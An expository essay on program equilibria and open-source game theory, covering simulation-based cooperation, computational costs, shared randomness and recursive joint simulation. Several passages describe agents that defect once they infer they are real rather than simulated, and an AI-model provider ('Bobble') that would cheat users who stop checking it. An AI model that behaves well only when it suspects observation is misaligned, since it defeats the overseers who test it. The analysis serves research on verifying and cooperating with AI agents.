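When factoring is hard, the factoring game also has an equilibrium in which Bob wins. His program would factor any number by brute force, so Alice has nothing to gain from sending a long number and sends 2. Fortnow and Santhanam call this equilibrium "spurious" because Bob's threat is not credible, since he would rather give up on a huge number than factor it.

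In an open-source game, this threat could be credible. If Alice could read Bob's program before choosing her number, she would see that it would keep factoring no matter how much the computing time reduced his payoff. She would then send 2, and he would never have to do the work. Fortnow's threat to simulate works the same way, because a program commits its owner to a long computation that it never has to run.

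Bob could also do the factoring in advance. If the size of his program doesn't reduce his payoff, he can store the factors of every number Alice might send in a table and look up the answer. The table would be impossibly large, but the example shows that discounting penalizes only computation done after the programs start running. A player who knows which programs it might meet could similarly simulate them beforehand and store their moves.

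*Program equilibria and complexity* (Vartiainen, 2007), a set of draft notes, studies a coin game in which the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1. Each player's payoff is then reduced according to the size of their program, rather than its computing time. Without this deduction, no program equilibrium exists, because a larger program can recognise and beat any finite set of smaller ones. As the deduction for a program of any given size approaches zero, both players' average payoffs approach −1. The coin game itself is zero-sum, so each player loses about one point to the deduction by using a larger program. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2015) constructs other competitive games without an equilibrium and suggests that they may help explain a "computational arms race".

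### When the coin costs something

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, let payoffs depend on any measure of a program's complexity, such as its running time, memory use or use of random numbers.

Such deductions can encourage cooperation. Suppose one player in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds starts by cooperating and then copies the other's previous move. The other player does best to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains it 2 points. It has to count the rounds to know when to defect, and counting takes memory. If there are 500 rounds and each is worth 1% less than the one before, those 2 points are worth only about 0.013. If the deduction for memory is larger than that, defecting in the last round isn't worthwhile, and both players can cooperate throughout.

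Deducting more for randomising has the opposite effect in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a program that always plays the same move has 1 deducted from its payoff, and a program that randomises has 2 deducted. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as choosing at random before the deduction, and better after it. So neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both use fixed moves, at least one of them could do better by switching, so the game has no equilibrium.

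Deducting computing time from the payoff hurts a simulator who can't commit. In the trust game, simulating and trusting blindly were equally good for Alice, so she was willing to choose between them by tossing a coin. If tossing the coin costs even one cent, she would rather pick one of the two, but neither is stable on its own. The game still has equilibria, unlike rock-paper-scissors with the same charge, but Alice walks out in all of them, so the players never cooperate.

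Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium always exists if randomising is free and players choose from a finite set of deterministic programs. They suggest that randomising might be free because the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium can describe what other players believe about someone who doesn't randomise. For instance, among 600 customers in Alice's position, 500 could always simulate and 100 could always trust blindly. But in an open-source game, Bobble would read their programs and defect on the 100 who never simulate.

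If Alice can commit, the coin is just another expense. Her program could toss a fair coin five times and simulate after 27 of the 32 possible sequences, a rate of 84.4%. This is enough to deter Bobble and leaves her with about $19,090, less the cost of the coin. Simulating every time would leave her with $18,000, so she should use the coin if it costs less than about $1,090. She won't drop it to save money, because Bobble would see the change in her code.

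A committed program also only has to simulate slightly more often than the threshold, so its rate doesn't have to be exact. The mixed equilibrium requires Alice to simulate with probability exactly 5/6, which no fixed number of fair coin tosses can produce. Halpern and Pass use the fact that coin tosses can't produce 1/3 either to show that rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium even if the first 10,000 steps of computing are free.

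A program that simulates at random needs enough randomness. In Fortnow's slides for a later talk, two players play ten rounds of the coin game, but one has only seven random coin tosses. That player can randomise for seven rounds and then has to play predictably, so the opponent wins the last three. Bobble could likewise predict when a program that has run out of random numbers will simulate.

A few random digits may be enough if predicting the sequence they generate takes a lot of computing. Halpern and Pass discuss a tennis player who uses a short random seed to generate a long sequence of serves. The receiver could try to find the pattern, but the effort would outweigh the gain. Alice's program could use a seed in the same way, stored where Bobble can't read it. If Bobble could predict every simulation, it would earn about 44.5 per play instead of 25. With δ = 1 − 10⁻¹², the prediction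 is worth making for a single play only if it takes fewer than about 5.8 × 10¹¹ steps, or just under ten minutes of computing. If Alice used the same seed for many plays, Bobble could spread the effort over all of them, so she would need a stronger generator or a new seed each time.

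## What if both players simulate each other and the recursion must stop?

In Fortnow's construction, two programs that differ by a space run each other forever. Oesterheld ends the chain with a random choice:

```
with probability ε:
    return cooperate
otherwise:
    return run(opponent's program, playing against this program)
```

Suppose Alice and Bob both submit this program in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each copy in the chain cooperates outright with probability ε. When one does, the copy above it makes the same move, and so on up to the real program. The chain ends with probability 1, and it always ends in cooperation. It contains at least k simulations with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so the average number is

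(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated game that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here every round before the last is simulated. The innermost copy plays the first round and the real program plays the last. As he told Filan, this method can turn any strategy that reacts only to the opponent's last move into a program that is exactly as exploitable as the strategy.

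### How often the program has to simulate

The same random choice also decides how often the program checks its opponent, since it simulates with probability 1 − ε. If Bob submits a program that always defects, he gets 4 when Alice's program doesn't simulate and 1 when it does. Defecting doesn't pay as long as

4ε + (1 − ε) ≤ 3, which means ε ≤ 2/3.

Alice's program must therefore simulate at least one third of the time, which matches the general threshold. At exactly one third, a chain contains only half a simulation on average.

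| ε | Simulation probability | Average number of simulations | Bob's payoff if he always defects | Alice's payoff if he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 90% | 9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.5 | 3 | 0.33 |

A low ε protects Alice better against programs that defect anyway, but it makes the chains much longer.

Defecting only some of the time doesn't help Bob either. If his program cooperates with probability p, Alice's cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and he earns

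3[ε + (1 − ε)p] + (1 − p) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p,

which rises with p when ε is below 2/3. With an ε of 10%, cooperating 60% of the time earns him 2.32, compared with 3 for cooperating every time. With Tennenholtz's programs, by contrast, there was an equilibrium in which he cooperated 60% of the time and earned 3.4.

The players don't have to agree on ε. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that two versions of the program are in equilibrium if neither ε is above 2/3 and at least one is above zero. One program can therefore simulate every time if the other sometimes doesn't. Oesterheld also proves that the program cooperates with several proof-based programs. One of these cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would lead the opponent to cooperate, which is easy to prove about a program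 that copies its opponent.

A long chain can still cause trouble when the opponent has a time limit. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes a program that simulates its opponent for one second and copies the answer, or defects if it has none by then. Suppose one second is enough for 100 runs of Alice's program. With an ε of 1%, the chain is too long 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time, and the time-limited program defects against a program that would have cooperated. With an ε of 10%, this happens about once in 38,000 plays.

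Oesterheld suggested to Filan that if Alice's program recognises that its opponent is built in the same way, it can draw the length of the chain of simulations at random and work out the result without running any of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the result is cooperation whatever the length, so the program doesn't need to draw one.

### Leaving the simulation to the other player

Suppose each player pays a fee c whenever their program starts a simulation, however long the chain is. Two copies of Oesterheld's program earn 3 − (1 − ε)c each. Bob can do better with a program that always cooperates. Alice's program will still cooperate when it simulates his, so he gets the full 3 and pays no fee. Mutual simulation is therefore no longer an equilibrium at any positive fee. Alice's best response to a program that always cooperates is to defect.

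In the earlier trust game, Alice was tempted to stop simulating Bobble, the company that offered her an AI assistant, whenever she expected it to be honest. Here both players have the same temptation, and each can leave the simulating to the other.

Garrabrant's *Prisoners' Dilemma with Costs to Modeling* describes the same problem for programs that search for proofs about each other. A program loses utility in proportion to how many layers of "it is provable that" its code contains. Even a small penalty makes it better to cooperate unconditionally than to look for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. The best response to an unconditional cooperator is to defect, and mutual defection is stable.

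Some cooperation can survive the fee if the players mix, as in the trust game. Suppose programs can run each other but can't read each other's code. Each player submits a program that always defects with probability q, and otherwise submits Oesterheld's program with simulation probability s. Against an opponent who does this, the average payoffs are:

- 3(1 − q) for always cooperating
- 3(1 − q) + sq − sc for Oesterheld's program, because a simulation raises its payoff against a defector from 0 to 1
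- (4 − 3s)(1 − q) + q for always defecting

The first two are equal when q = c, and the first and third are equal when s(1 − q) = 1/3. With a fee of 0.06, each player submits a defector 6% of the time, the other programs simulate about 35% of the time, and each player earns 2.82 on average. Overall, each player simulates in one play out of three, whatever the fee. This equilibrium exists for fees below 2/3. At 2/3, the players would earn no more than by always defecting.

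It doesn't survive if programs can read each other's code for free. A program that recognised defectors from their code would earn 2.88, because it could defect against them without losing payoff to a simulation.

### Requiring the opponent to retaliate

An obvious fix is for Alice's program to cooperate only with programs that would punish a defector. If Bob then cooperated unconditionally to avoid the fee, Alice's program would defect against him.

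Oesterheld's note covers a program of this kind called PrudentBot. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector with at least some probability θ. Oesterheld's own program defects against an unconditional defector with probability 1 − ε, so PrudentBot cooperates with it only if θ is at most 1 − ε. A program that simulates as rarely as possible may fail this test. Simulating one third of the time is just enough to make defection unprofitable, but a PrudentBot with a θ of 50% will still defect. PrudentBot then earns 3 and the other program earns 1/3.

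Bob can also pass PrudentBot's test without simulating anything. His program only has to defect if its opponent's code matches that of the standard unconditional defector, and cooperate otherwise. It would then cooperate with a defector whose code differed only by an extra space. In *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, an attempt to identify programs that won't exploit a cooperator runs into a similar problem. If the test runs a program against a simple opponent, the program can recognise that opponent and behave differently in the real game.

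The post's second idea is to edit the opponent's code before analysing it, replacing each call that simulates the tester with the answer "cooperate". If the edited program can no longer defect, the tester cooperates with it. We could also test for retaliation by inserting "defect" and checking that the program then defects. An unconditional cooperator would fail this test. But according to the post, two copies of the tester defect against each other, because neither contains a call that simulates its opponent.

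This is difficult in general because, if two programs always cooperate with each other, their simulations never change what they do. Either player could delete the simulation and save the fee, so something must penalize the deletion. The other program therefore has to detect that the simulation is missing, and it can't do this from its opponent's move, which is the same as before.

The program needs to know whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. Oesterheld told Filan that this question is hard even to define, because a program makes only one move against a given opponent, and asking what would follow from another move means reasoning about something that doesn't happen. He thinks the question would be easier if programs could only run each other, since one could then replace every call to a program with a fixed move.

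Alice's program could instead check Bob's code for the simulation. Suppose both programs defect unless the other's code simulates at least one third of the time. Each player then earns 3 − c/3, while a player who deletes the simulation gets at most 1, so this is stable at fees up to 6. But each program has to recognise the other's simulation code, which two programmers may write differently. If the players can agree on how to write it, their programs might as well compare whole programs, as Fortnow's do, and not simulate at all.

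Oesterheld also questions whether it is wise to exploit an unconditional cooperator. Bob might have picked his program at random from a list whose first program always cooperates. The second runs Alice's program against the first and copies the move Alice's program makes, the third does the same with the second, and so on. If Alice's program defects against one program on the list, she gains 1 when she meets it and loses 3 when she meets the next one. She therefore has no reason to defect as long as each program is at least a third as likely as the one before, even though her program can see which one it is facing. A fee undermines this scheme too, because Bob would rather submit the first program every time.

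### Three or more players

With three players, the natural extension is to simulate both opponents. Each run then starts two more with probability 1 − ε, so the average number of simulations at depth k is [2(1 − ε)]ᵏ. Cooper and colleagues show that the expected running time is infinite if ε is 1/2 or less. Below 1/2, the program may never finish. The probability h that it does satisfies

h = ε + (1 − ε)h²,

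because it finishes if it doesn't simulate or if both of its simulations finish. The relevant solution is h = ε/(1 − ε). With an ε of 10%, the program has only an 11% chance of ever returning a move.

Sometimes it is enough to simulate one opponent chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a three-player dilemma in which each player either gives 1 to everyone, including themselves, or keeps 2. If one player's program always defects, each of the others simulates it directly with probability (1 − ε)/2, and otherwise may find a defection by simulating the third program. Overall, each of them defects with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε). A player gains 1 by defecting and loses 1 for each opponent who defects in response, so defecting brings no expected benefit if ε is at most 1/3, which means the programs have to simulate at least two thirds of the time.

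This doesn't work if the players need to know who defected first. In another example, players 2 and 3 can each give 3 to everyone or keep 8, and player 1 can punish either of them by moving 3 from one to the other. If player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3. If it then punishes the wrong player, the 3 goes to the one who should have been punished.

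Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. Each program gets a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and looks for the first one below ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.05. The program first runs everyone's program, including its own, on the list starting at 0.05, where the copies act immediately. It then runs them all on the list starting at 0.9, where they see one earlier round, and then on the list starting at 0.4, where they see two. Finally, it makes its own move after seeing three rounds. Every branch stops at the same number, so the recursion always ends.

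Even so, the expected running time is infinite if at least two of the programs have an ε below 1/2. A program that looks back three rounds runs copies that look back two, one and zero rounds, and each of those starts its own simulations. With three players, looking back ten rounds takes 4¹⁰ runs, or about a million. Most of them are repeats, since each round has only three different simulations. Storing the results reduces the total to 30 simulations and makes the expected running time finite.

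### Why shared randomness helps

If all the real programs receive the same list, they reconstruct the same history. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case. Any achievable payoffs that give every player more than their minimax payoff can arise in an equilibrium if ε is small enough.

The programs in the proof also have to punish any program that uses private random numbers. Oesterheld told Filan that one might want to allow exceptions, such as for a player who needs to choose a password. The programs must also share a source of randomness. If they use different values of ε, they still finish, but they no longer correspond to players in a repeated game.

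Without a shared list, each program simulates a different history, and the players may fail to coordinate on punishing a defector. In an example by Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces to divide. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, but if both others hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects at random three quarters of the time. Each of the other programs finds a defection in at most three quarters of plays, independently of what the others find and of what the first pirate actually does. Both therefore hire a lawyer in at most 9/16 of plays. In the remaining 7/16, the first pirate gets 14 from defecting and 10 from cooperating, or 13 on average. Overall, this earns

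9 × 9/16 + 13 × 7/16 = 10.75,

which is better than cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead, the first pirate still gets about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no set of programs that rely only on simulation can make full cooperation an equilibrium here, provided that they can't punish a player by refusing to halt.

Private random numbers are enough if each player's effect on the others' payoffs doesn't depend on what anyone else does. This is true of the game in which players 2 and 3 can keep 8. Player 2 gains 5 by defecting, but loses 3 when player 3 responds by defecting and another 3 when player 1 moves money away. Player 2's average payoff doesn't depend on whether both responses come in the same play. Each response occurs with probability at least 1 − ε, so player 2 doesn't gain on average by defecting if 6(1 − ε) is at least 5. The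 programs must therefore simulate at least five times in six.

### Watching the same simulation

Kovarik and colleagues study a simpler way for the players to see the same history. In recursive joint simulation, each player submits an agent to a device that simulates the agents' interaction and shows every agent the result. The simulated agents first watch a further simulation, and so on until the recursion stops at random.

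```
function history(Alice, Bob):
    with probability p:
        earlier = history(Alice, Bob)
    otherwise:
        earlier = an empty list
    a = Alice's move after seeing earlier
    b = Bob's move after seeing earlier
    return earlier with (a, b) added at the end
```

Only the last pair of moves in the list is real, and it alone determines the payoffs.

The simulated agents have to be able to watch simulations of their own. If the device ran a single simulation in which the agents saw nothing, agents who had watched a simulation would know they were real. Their moves could no longer influence anyone, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma they would defect whatever they had seen. The simulated agents would then have no reason to cooperate either.

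Kovarik and colleagues prove that the recursive version is equivalent to a repeated game. The deepest simulation finishes first, so it corresponds to the first round, and the real interaction corresponds to the last. The probability of exactly k simulations is pᵏ(1 − p), so this is also the probability that the real interaction is round k + 1.

In an ordinary repeated game, every round counts and another round follows with probability p. The players reach round k + 1 with probability pᵏ. If we multiply all payoffs by 1 − p to put them on the same scale, that round contributes pᵏ(1 − p) times its payoff to the average, as before. Every combination of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games, so the equilibria are the same. The usual folk theorem for repeated games carries over, for any number of players, if p is close enough to 1.

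### Am I real?

An agent in this game sees how many simulations came before its move, but not how many levels there are above it. If the agent has seen m simulations, the total number is at least m. It is exactly m + n with probability

pᵐ⁺ⁿ(1 − p)/pᵐ = pⁿ(1 − p).

This is the chance that the agent is n levels below reality, and it doesn't depend on m. The agent is real with probability 1 − p, however many simulations it has watched. At p = 99%, it should be 99% sure that it is in a simulation.

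Philosophers disagree about how to form beliefs in situations like this. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a person may wake up twice without remembering the first time, and competing rules differ on how likely she should think each possibility is. The disagreement matters much less here, because an agent can't face the same decision twice in one play. When it is about to move, it knows how many simulations it has seen, and at most one level in each play has that number. Most of the competing rules therefore give the same answer. One rule gives a different answer, but it would also give odd beliefs in ordinary repeated games.

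Suppose both agents cooperate until they see a defection in any of the simulations and defect from then on, a strategy known as grim trigger. Bob's agent has seen only cooperation and considers defecting. With probability 1 − p, it is real and gets Bob 4. Otherwise, the agents above it see the defection, Alice's agent defects in the real game, and Bob gets at most 1. Since cooperating would get him 3, defecting doesn't pay as long as

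4(1 − p) + p ≤ 3, which means p ≥ 1/3.

This is the same threshold as for Oesterheld's program, and at the limit the average number of simulations is again one half. Bob's agent cares only about the real payoff, and it cooperates because the agents above it will probably use its move as evidence.

### When the budget runs out

The probability of another simulation may depend on how many there have been. Let p₀ be the chance of a first simulation, p₁ the chance of a second one after that, and so on. The round with t simulations before it then has weight

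p₀ × p₁ × … × pₜ₋₁ × (1 − pₜ).

Suppose the players can afford at most three simulations, and the chances are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The weights are 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. (The published example lists 0.8 four times before the zero, which would give five rounds.)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this cap destroys cooperation if the agents know about it. An agent that has seen three simulations knows it must be real, so it defects. An agent that has seen two expects the agents above it, if there are any, to defect whatever it does, so it defects too. The same reasoning applies to agents that have seen one simulation or none. A random stop avoids this because there is always a chance of another level above. Running every simulation until the budget is used up also fails, since the real agents always know they are real.

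How the simulations end therefore matters more than how many there are. Stopping with probability p = 1/2 supports cooperation with an average of one simulation, while the capped version supports no cooperation even though it averages almost two. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a human overseer who has to pull a lever for every new level and eventually runs out of patience. This can work as well as a coin, as long as the agents can't tell when the overseer is about to stop.

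A commenter on *A failed solution to open-source game theory* proposed giving each program in an ordinary program game a fixed number of steps, some of which it can pass to the simulations it starts. The same problem could arise there if programs can see how many steps they have left. The real program starts with the full number, so a dishonest program could defect when it has all its steps and cooperate when it has fewer.

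A known cap is less harmful in games with more than one equilibrium. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma again has the extra action "scorch", which leaves both players with 0 whatever the other does. If both scorch, neither can gain by switching, so mutual scorching is a second equilibrium, worse for both players than mutual defection. Suppose also that the device runs one simulation with probability p and otherwise runs none. Agents that have seen a simulation then know they are real. They can both defect if it showed cooperation and both scorch if it showed a defection. An agent that has seen nothing expects 3(1 − p) + p from cooperating and 4(1 − p) from defecting, so it cooperates if p is at least 1/2. At p = 1/2, each player earns 2 on average, compared with 1 from mutual defection.

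### Who decides whether to pay

Kovarik and colleagues leave the cost of simulation to future work, but the automatic case is easy to solve. Suppose the device charges each player c for every simulation it runs. The device sets the number of simulations before any agent moves, so no agent can reduce the fee by behaving differently. The fee lowers every strategy's average payoff by the same amount, cp/(1 − p), so cooperation still requires p to be at least 1/3.

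The fee affects whether the players want to use the device. At p = 1/3, each player pays c/2 on average and gains from cooperating if the fee c is below 4. At p = 99%, each pays 99c on average and gains only if c is below about 0.02. The players should therefore choose a device whose probability of simulating is only slightly above the threshold.

Letting the agents choose brings back the free-riding problem. Suppose the device asks them before each simulation and runs it only if both agree to pay. If Bob's agent expects cooperation, it can refuse. Neither agent then sees a defection, both cooperate, and Bob saves the fee. But if agents always refuse, no simulations run, so each agent knows it is real and defects.

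The agents could prevent this if each could see the other refuse and defected in response. Bob would then get 1 by refusing, and agreeing would be better for him as long as the expected fees were below 2. Under this rule, agents punish the missing simulation itself, as Fortnow's programs punish a missing comparison. The rule also changes the problem of belief. Kovarik and colleagues note that agents asked for consent would have to answer before knowing how many simulations were below them, so one agent could face the same decision several times in a single play.

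### Unfair agreements

Like other folk theorems, the one for joint simulation allows lopsided outcomes. Kovarik and colleagues give an example in which Bob's agent defects whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10, but uses grim trigger to make Alice's agent cooperate every time. With p = 99%, Bob's agent defects in about 10.5% of plays, and Alice earns about 2.69 on average while Bob earns about 3.10. Alice's agent keeps cooperating because if it defected, it would probably be doing so in a simulation, which would lead to mutual defection in the real game.

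In some games, the theorem even allows outcomes that are worse for everyone than the original equilibrium. Kovarik and colleagues reply that players would have to choose to use the device, by handing their decisions to agents that it can simulate. They expect players to do this only if they would all do better than in the original game.

This is a good reason to expect that nobody ends up worse off, but it doesn't guarantee a fair division. An agreement that gave Alice 1.1 and Bob 3.6 would still be better for her than mutual defection. She would do better if she could commit first to an agent that plays tit for tat. If p is at least 1/3, Bob would then gain nothing by defecting, and both would get 3.
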